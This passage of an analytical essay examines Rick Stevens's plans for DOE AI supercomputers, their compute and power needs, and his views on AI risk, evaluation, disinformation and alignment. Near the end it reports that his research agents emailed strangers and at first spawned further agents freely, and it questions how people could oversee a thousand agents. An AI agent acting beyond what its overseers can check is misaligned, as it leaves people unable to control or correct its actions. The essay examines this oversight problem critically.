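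AlphaFold also fits poorly with the view that the government has to build its own models, because a company built it. The government contributed the data, which scientists had been collecting since Brookhaven National Laboratory started the catalogue in 1971.

### Equinox, Solstice and the machine that opened first

In October 2025 DOE announced two AI supercomputers for Argonne, to be built with Nvidia and Oracle. According to DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, Equinox would have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and Solstice 100,000. NVIDIA (2025) expected Equinox to be available in the first half of 2026. Gil later gave 2027 as the date for the 100,000-GPU machine.

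Neither seems to have opened yet. ALCF, which will host Equinox, describes both as "still in early stages of development". Oak Ridge's Lux went live in November 2026, the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to do so, according to *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026). *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) describes Lux, which uses AMD's chips, as the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and DOE. Lux entered the TOP500 in 14th place, but that ranking is a poor guide to its speed at AI work.

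Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* gives the advertised combined speed of the Argonne machines as up to 2,200 exaflops, which seems to be more than double what Stevens wanted for 2030. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* warns that this number "deserves a little decoding". Divided among 110,000 GPUs, it comes to 20 petaflops each (a petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop). A Blackwell chip reaches that speed only with 4-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips zeros. With 16-bit numbers, it runs at about 2.5 petaflops.

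Stevens seems to have been counting in 16-bit numbers. He equated 200 AI exaflops with ten times the power of the current exascale machines, which puts those at about 20, close to his 22.9 for Aurora. On that measure the machines compare as follows, with his 40% efficiency for the training run:

| Machine | GPUs | State in early December 2026 | AI exaflops (16-bit) | Time to train the trillion-parameter model |
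|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 63,744 | Operating | 22.9 | 113 days |
| Lux | Similar to Equinox, according to Gil | Operating | Probably similar to Equinox | Probably similar to Equinox |
| Equinox | 10,000 | Announced | About 25 | About 104 days |
| Solstice | 100,000 | Announced | About 250 | About 10 days |

So Equinox would be roughly a second Aurora for AI, but AI work wouldn't have to share it with simulations. The FASST plan called for 20 AI exaflops in fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. If Lux is as big as Gil said, DOE got about that much, seven weeks late and without the FASST bill. Next year's target of 100 depends on Solstice, whose design may also have changed. *NVIDIA, DOE Build 100K-GPU Supercomputer for Science*, in gentic news, reports that Solstice will use Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and reach 5,000 exaflops, presumably also at very low precision.

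Companies still build much faster than national laboratories. Don Clark described Stevens's frustration about this in a New York Times article, *To Meld A.I. With Supercomputers, National Labs Are Picking Up the Pace* (2025). Amazon, Microsoft and xAI installed large AI systems in months, while the laboratories often took five years or more to develop a supercomputer. Equinox is late, but it is still quick by the laboratories' standards.

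Clark reported that the speed has come from a new kind of deal in which Nvidia, AMD and Oracle pay some of the costs. For Solstice, however, Lockwood found no clear information on who was paying, where the machine would stand or what research it was for. Argonne has also asked companies to suggest business models for AI supercomputing at the laboratory. These arrangements matter for Stevens's argument because DOE cannot plan a year of training runs on a machine without knowing how much of it the department controls.

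Gil told Power Magazine that the new clusters are meant to train fast stand-ins for slow simulations and to customise frontier models for science. Customising a model needs much less computing than training one from scratch, the task for which Stevens had calculated his exaflop figures.

### GPUs for every scientist, and the power to run them

Running AI assistants would require GPUs in addition to those used for training. In his July 2025 keynote, Stevens estimated that each scientist would need two to four GPUs for an assistant that works about a hundred times faster than a person, AIwire reported. The 17 laboratories have 40,000 scientists, according to Gil. Assistants for all of them would need 80,000 to 160,000 GPUs, which could occupy all of Solstice and leave nothing for training.

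In the FASST plan, Stevens had similarly set aside 200 AI exaflops for running models, on top of 200 for training them. Providing 200 exaflops would take about 80,000 Blackwell GPUs, or four for each of the 20,000 users he planned for 2030.

Solstice is planned to draw 200 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware, which is two kilowatts per GPU if the figure includes cooling and everything else. At that rate, the assistants for 40,000 scientists would draw 160 to 320 megawatts. DOE's supercomputers used to need 30 to 50 megawatts, according to Gil, but companies now plan data centres of several gigawatts. The laboratories' demand looks manageable by comparison. Assistants for a million researchers would need four to eight gigawatts.

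Stevens acknowledges the energy problem, but he thinks the electricity produces something new. He compares AI with the steam engine, which turned heat into mechanical work, and says data centres "take power and energy and translate that into cognitive labor". His own numbers make this look surprisingly efficient. Four to eight kilowatts per scientist, divided by a hundredfold speed, is 40 to 80 watts for one person's worth of work, and Gil notes that a human brain runs on about 20. But the result depends entirely on the hundredfold figure, a rough estimate for a future assistant. If the assistant is only ten times faster, the same work takes 400 to 800 watts.

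Stevens also wanted much more efficient hardware. In his 2024 slides, he set a goal of 1,000 AI exaflops from 100 megawatts. Solstice, as first announced, would deliver about 250 AI exaflops at 16-bit precision from 200 megawatts, about an eighth of his target efficiency.

### Whether science needs ever larger models

Demand for computing also depends on the size of the models. When Stevens and his partners created the Trillion Parameter Consortium, they expected models to reach 20 to 30 trillion parameters by about 2025, according to BigDATAwire. As far as anyone outside the companies that build them can tell, models did not get that large by then.

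Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs RIKEN's supercomputing centre, told the consortium's 2025 conference why he no longer wanted to build ever larger models. Growing from one trillion parameters to 20 trillion would take several thousand times more computing, he said, and only someone like Elon Musk could afford it. Stevens's rule gives a lower figure, 20 times the computing if the data stay the same and 400 times if they grow in proportion. Matsuoka's conclusion still holds, because even at 400 times, Solstice would need more than 11 years to train a single model.

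He proposed instead to use the new reasoning models in "an ensemble of models" that divide the work like a group of specialists. ModCon, with its 16 teams, is closer to this than to the giant models that gave the consortium its name. An ensemble still requires large machines, because thousands of scientists running several models at once need a great many GPUs. But it weakens the case for a machine that can train one enormous model in a few days, and strengthens the case for spending on data and on running existing models.

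## What Stevens says about AI risk

Stevens discussed AI risk at some length as one of four witnesses at the Senate hearing of September 2023. In Rev's transcript, *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*, he talks about three problems. People could deliberately use AI to do harm, AI systems could fail to do what people want (a failure of alignment), and AI could damage public life, for example by spreading false information.

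In a backup section at the end of his May 2024 slides for FASST, Stevens sorted the risks into two lists:

| Risks to society in general | Risks to global security |
|---|---|
| Disinformation and deepfakes | Autonomous weapons and swarms |
| Surveillance and violations of privacy | New biological threats |
| Social and behavioural engineering | Nuclear proliferation |
| Bias and discrimination | New approaches to chemical weapons |
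| Market manipulation | Faster cyberwarfare |

Nearly every item on these two lists is something people would do with AI. Neither includes an AI system that pursues the wrong goals by itself, although three slides later Stevens put alignment with human values first among his goals for trustworthy AI.

### Misuse

In his written testimony, Stevens warned that a small group working in secret with powerful enough AI could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. This follows from his case for AI in science, because a tool that speeds up scientists' work will also speed up the work of malicious scientists. He also expected developers to build some future models in secret, although until then other scientists had usually heard about new models quickly.

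Senator Joe Manchin, who chaired the hearing, was worried about a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training asked chatbots about causing a pandemic and got alarming answers within an hour. Anna Puglisi, a former US counterintelligence officer then at Georgetown University, pointed out that many steps, and a lot of biology, separate such information from large-scale harm.

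Puglisi's point means the exercise can show only what chatbots would tell the students, not what the students could do. It is also somewhat reassuring, because each further step takes skill and gives the authorities another chance to notice. But Stevens wants AI that plans experiments and robots that carry them out. Such tools are meant to remove practical obstacles, so her point will be less reassuring unless the tools' owners control who uses them and for what.

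### Why he thinks nobody can withdraw the technology

When Manchin asked how to put the cat back in the box, Stevens replied, "There's no putting Pandora back in the box." He expected everyone to have a very powerful AI assistant in their pocket within a few years. He therefore saw the government's job as detecting harmful uses and limiting them, by law or by technical means, "before something dramatically bad happens".

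Stevens is right about models that anyone can already download, since nobody can recall the copies. But governments might still be able to control the next generation. Stevens himself testified that state-of-the-art systems take millions of dollars of computing time and large teams of researchers, which few institutions have, and a few large projects are much easier to regulate than millions of users.

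In his 2024 slides, Stevens explains why this might not last. One slide shows the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order on AI, 10<sup>26</sup> operations for a training run. By Stevens's rule, a trillion-parameter model trained on as many tokens as GPT-4 falls just under it, at 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on the same number of tokens, which works out to about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a sixteenth of the threshold.

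Stevens expected better data to give smaller models the same capability. Halving both a model's parameters and its training tokens cuts the computing needed for training to a quarter. He also expected more efficient ways for a model to compare the tokens in a long text, work that normally quadruples when the text doubles in length. A dangerous capability that only the largest models have today could therefore appear later in a model far below any such threshold. The reasoning model he was running on his laptop in July 2025 had just 32 billion parameters, according to AIwire.

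### Testing models with other models

Stevens told Manchin that more than 1,000 large language models were circulating in the United States and more than 100 in China. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards, had a framework for managing AI risk, but it relied on human evaluators, which Stevens said would not scale. He wanted to use supercomputers and other AI systems to test models, so that an assessor could declare a model safe because it contained no knowledge of how to cause a pandemic.

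By May 2024 Stevens put the number of models at over 600,000. Testing them all would take an expert about 2,700 working years at one day per model. That figure overstates the problem, because Stevens noted on the same slide that only a handful of the models were big. Experts could test those by hand and leave the rest to machines, at least until small models become as capable as the big ones.

Automated testing can show that a model gives a dangerous answer, but no set of questions can prove that it never will. Stevens listed as an open question how to assess everything a model knows about a field. Until someone answers it, nobody can certify that a model lacks a particular piece of knowledge. The AI system that grades the answers can also be wrong, so people have to check at least some of its work.

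These problems were still unsolved in 2026. At a Washington conference that March, speakers in many sessions warned that evaluations and standards were lagging behind what policymakers wanted from them, according to *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026).

Stevens's consortium is developing a version of his idea. Slides from ModCon (2026) describe a set of AI agents that examine a model. The first compiles a dossier from the model's code, training method and parameters. Others estimate how uncertain the model's outputs are, look for weaknesses to exploit, and suggest defences. A team can run the agents on a laptop or have them check each new version of its code automatically. The agents should help DOE's teams find faults early, but they would be harder to use on a commercial model, because the company would have to hand over the code and parameters.

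### Disinformation

Senator Mazie Hirono asked about false stories that had discouraged survivors of the Maui wildfires from seeking federal help. Stevens recommended systems to detect fakes, enforcement of existing laws, and compulsory watermarks, which are hidden signals in AI output that software can recognise. He also wanted governments and other official sources to mark their own information.

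Less than an hour later, Senator Angus King asked whether Congress could make platforms label AI material, and Stevens called that approach "flawed". He expected hundreds or thousands of AI generators, many of them open models from abroad. A developer in Russia or China could ignore an American rule, and the unmarked fakes might then pass as real.

His alternative was to authenticate real content at its source. A recording of a real meeting, for example, would carry a tag showing that it was genuine. This is better than relying on watermarks, which require the cooperation of whoever makes the fake, because honest publishers want people to recognise their work. But a tag only shows where a recording came from. King did not want the government deciding what was true, and Stevens agreed that truth was a separate issue, since people can lie in a real meeting. Tags could also cause trouble in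 an emergency like the one on Maui, where a resident's genuine phone video might look suspicious because it had no tag.

### DOE as a "trusted neutral party"

Stevens told the Senate that DOE could help develop the science of AI risk assessment as a "trusted neutral party". In his 2024 slides he added that regulators would need expertise independent of the industry they regulate. David Turk, then deputy energy secretary, gave what may be a better reason at the hearing, which is that companies cannot know about every threat they should test for because much of the information is secret. DOE has its own intelligence branch and runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so its experts can recognise a dangerous answer that a company's staff might miss.

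The obvious objection is that DOE would be both building and judging frontier models. The US government made the same mistake with the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress broke up in 1974 largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The commission's research and weapons work later passed to DOE. Stevens's own jobs show how close the two roles are. He directs ModCon, which has teams for building models, evaluating them and testing their safety. He is also deputy director of the Genesis Mission's technical leadership team, according to slides from the Livermore weapons laboratory (LLNL, 2026).

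In Stevens's defence, DOE does not sell chatbots, and people who have built large models know where to look for faults. His proposal is also more limited than the word "neutral" suggests, since DOE would develop the methods and could give them to regulators, who would make the decisions. This arrangement would work reasonably well for companies' models, but someone outside DOE should test DOE's own.

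DOE's independence from the companies is also less clear than it was in 2023. ModCon "strongly" encourages Genesis teams to work with industry, including through in-kind contributions. In a talk that OpenAI posted in July 2026, Stevens said Amazon would probably pay for his agents to try to reproduce 1,000 papers in ten days. Such deals are normal in research, but they would be awkward if DOE had to report that a partner's model was dangerous.

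The 2023 executive order gave DOE a formal role in testing AI models. As Stevens summarised it, the department was to lead work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI through its nuclear weapons agency. It had to develop tools to test whether models could produce dangerous information, and guardrails to prevent it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it no longer gives DOE a mandate to test other people's models.

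### Alignment and a "super-intelligence for science"

Stevens told the senators about alignment, "We don't know how to do it," and said that companies, laboratories and universities didn't know either. He wanted a programme of basic research to find out. Yet about 15 minutes earlier, he had asked them to commit to a decade of building the most powerful AI for science. He said some might call it an artificial general intelligence for science, "or perhaps a super ...". In his written testimony, he set the goal of AI techniques that go beyond human reasoning.

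Research on AI safety is far from finished. In May 2026, Singapore hosted an international meeting to set the field's priorities and attract enough investment for safety research to keep pace with AI's capabilities, according to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

Stevens testified that the programme should support basic research on AI safety and design its systems for human oversight from the start. Putting safety researchers inside the programme makes sense, because they need access to powerful models. Some of the programme is also less alarming than it sounds. Argonne says ModCon is building "self-improving" models, but ModCon uses the term for models that retrain on new data when their predictions drift from the latest measurements. Software can also check some of what people want from a scientific model, such as whether its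 answers obey the laws of physics.

Stevens did not say when the programme should stop. Nothing in his testimony would require the builders to wait if its models became much more capable and alignment research made no progress.

Human oversight also gets harder as agents do more. One of Stevens's agents found that a new paper's supplementary data were missing from the website and emailed the authors, who sent the file a day later. The email was useful and harmless, but it means that his agents can contact strangers. Stevens at first limited how freely his agents could create more agents, and the work sped up once he had that under control. He said they use Argonne's machines "with proper supervision" but did not explain what that involves. BigDATAwire reported that at the 2025 conference he asked what one scientist could do with 1,000 agents, a number that would leave the scientist about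 29 seconds to check on each in an eight-hour day.

Stevens's emphasis had also changed by May 2024, eight months after the hearing. On one of the first slides in his case for FASST, he complained that the US government had focused on mitigating AI risks "rather than exploiting advantage". If he meant that the government worried too much, this is hard to reconcile with his warnings to the Senate. But he may have been talking about money, since he said on the same slide that the government was underinvesting in frontier AI outside defence. Even so, the complaint was not quite fair. His own summary of the 2023 executive order shows that it directed DOE to help build foundation models as well as to test for dangers, though an executive order cannot supply the funding.

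### What the "cognitive labor" is for

Stevens came back to the subject of goals in his July 2025 keynote. He asked what relationship scientists should have with an engine that turns power into "cognitive labor", and what its goals should be. He called this "the question of our age".

Choosing AI's goals is a different problem from alignment, since people could agree on what AI should do without knowing how to make it do that, or could control it perfectly and use it for something terrible. Stevens left his question open, at least in the accounts that AIwire and BigDATAwire published. According to TPC's programme, the opening keynote would explore "embedding human values in autonomous goal setting", but neither outlet reported a method for doing so. Ian Foster, speaking at the same conference, had a partial answer about the relationship with scientists, which was that he thought science would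 probably need fewer of them. A year later, the consortium's conference included a discussion session on safety and alignment in AI agents, which Argonne listed under Charlie Catlett's name.

In his 2026 talk to the OpenAI audience, Stevens did not discuss pausing AI development, regulating it or losing control of it. The published accounts of his 2025 keynote and the summary of his interview with GovCIO Media & Research do not mention these subjects either. His current views on them are unknown.
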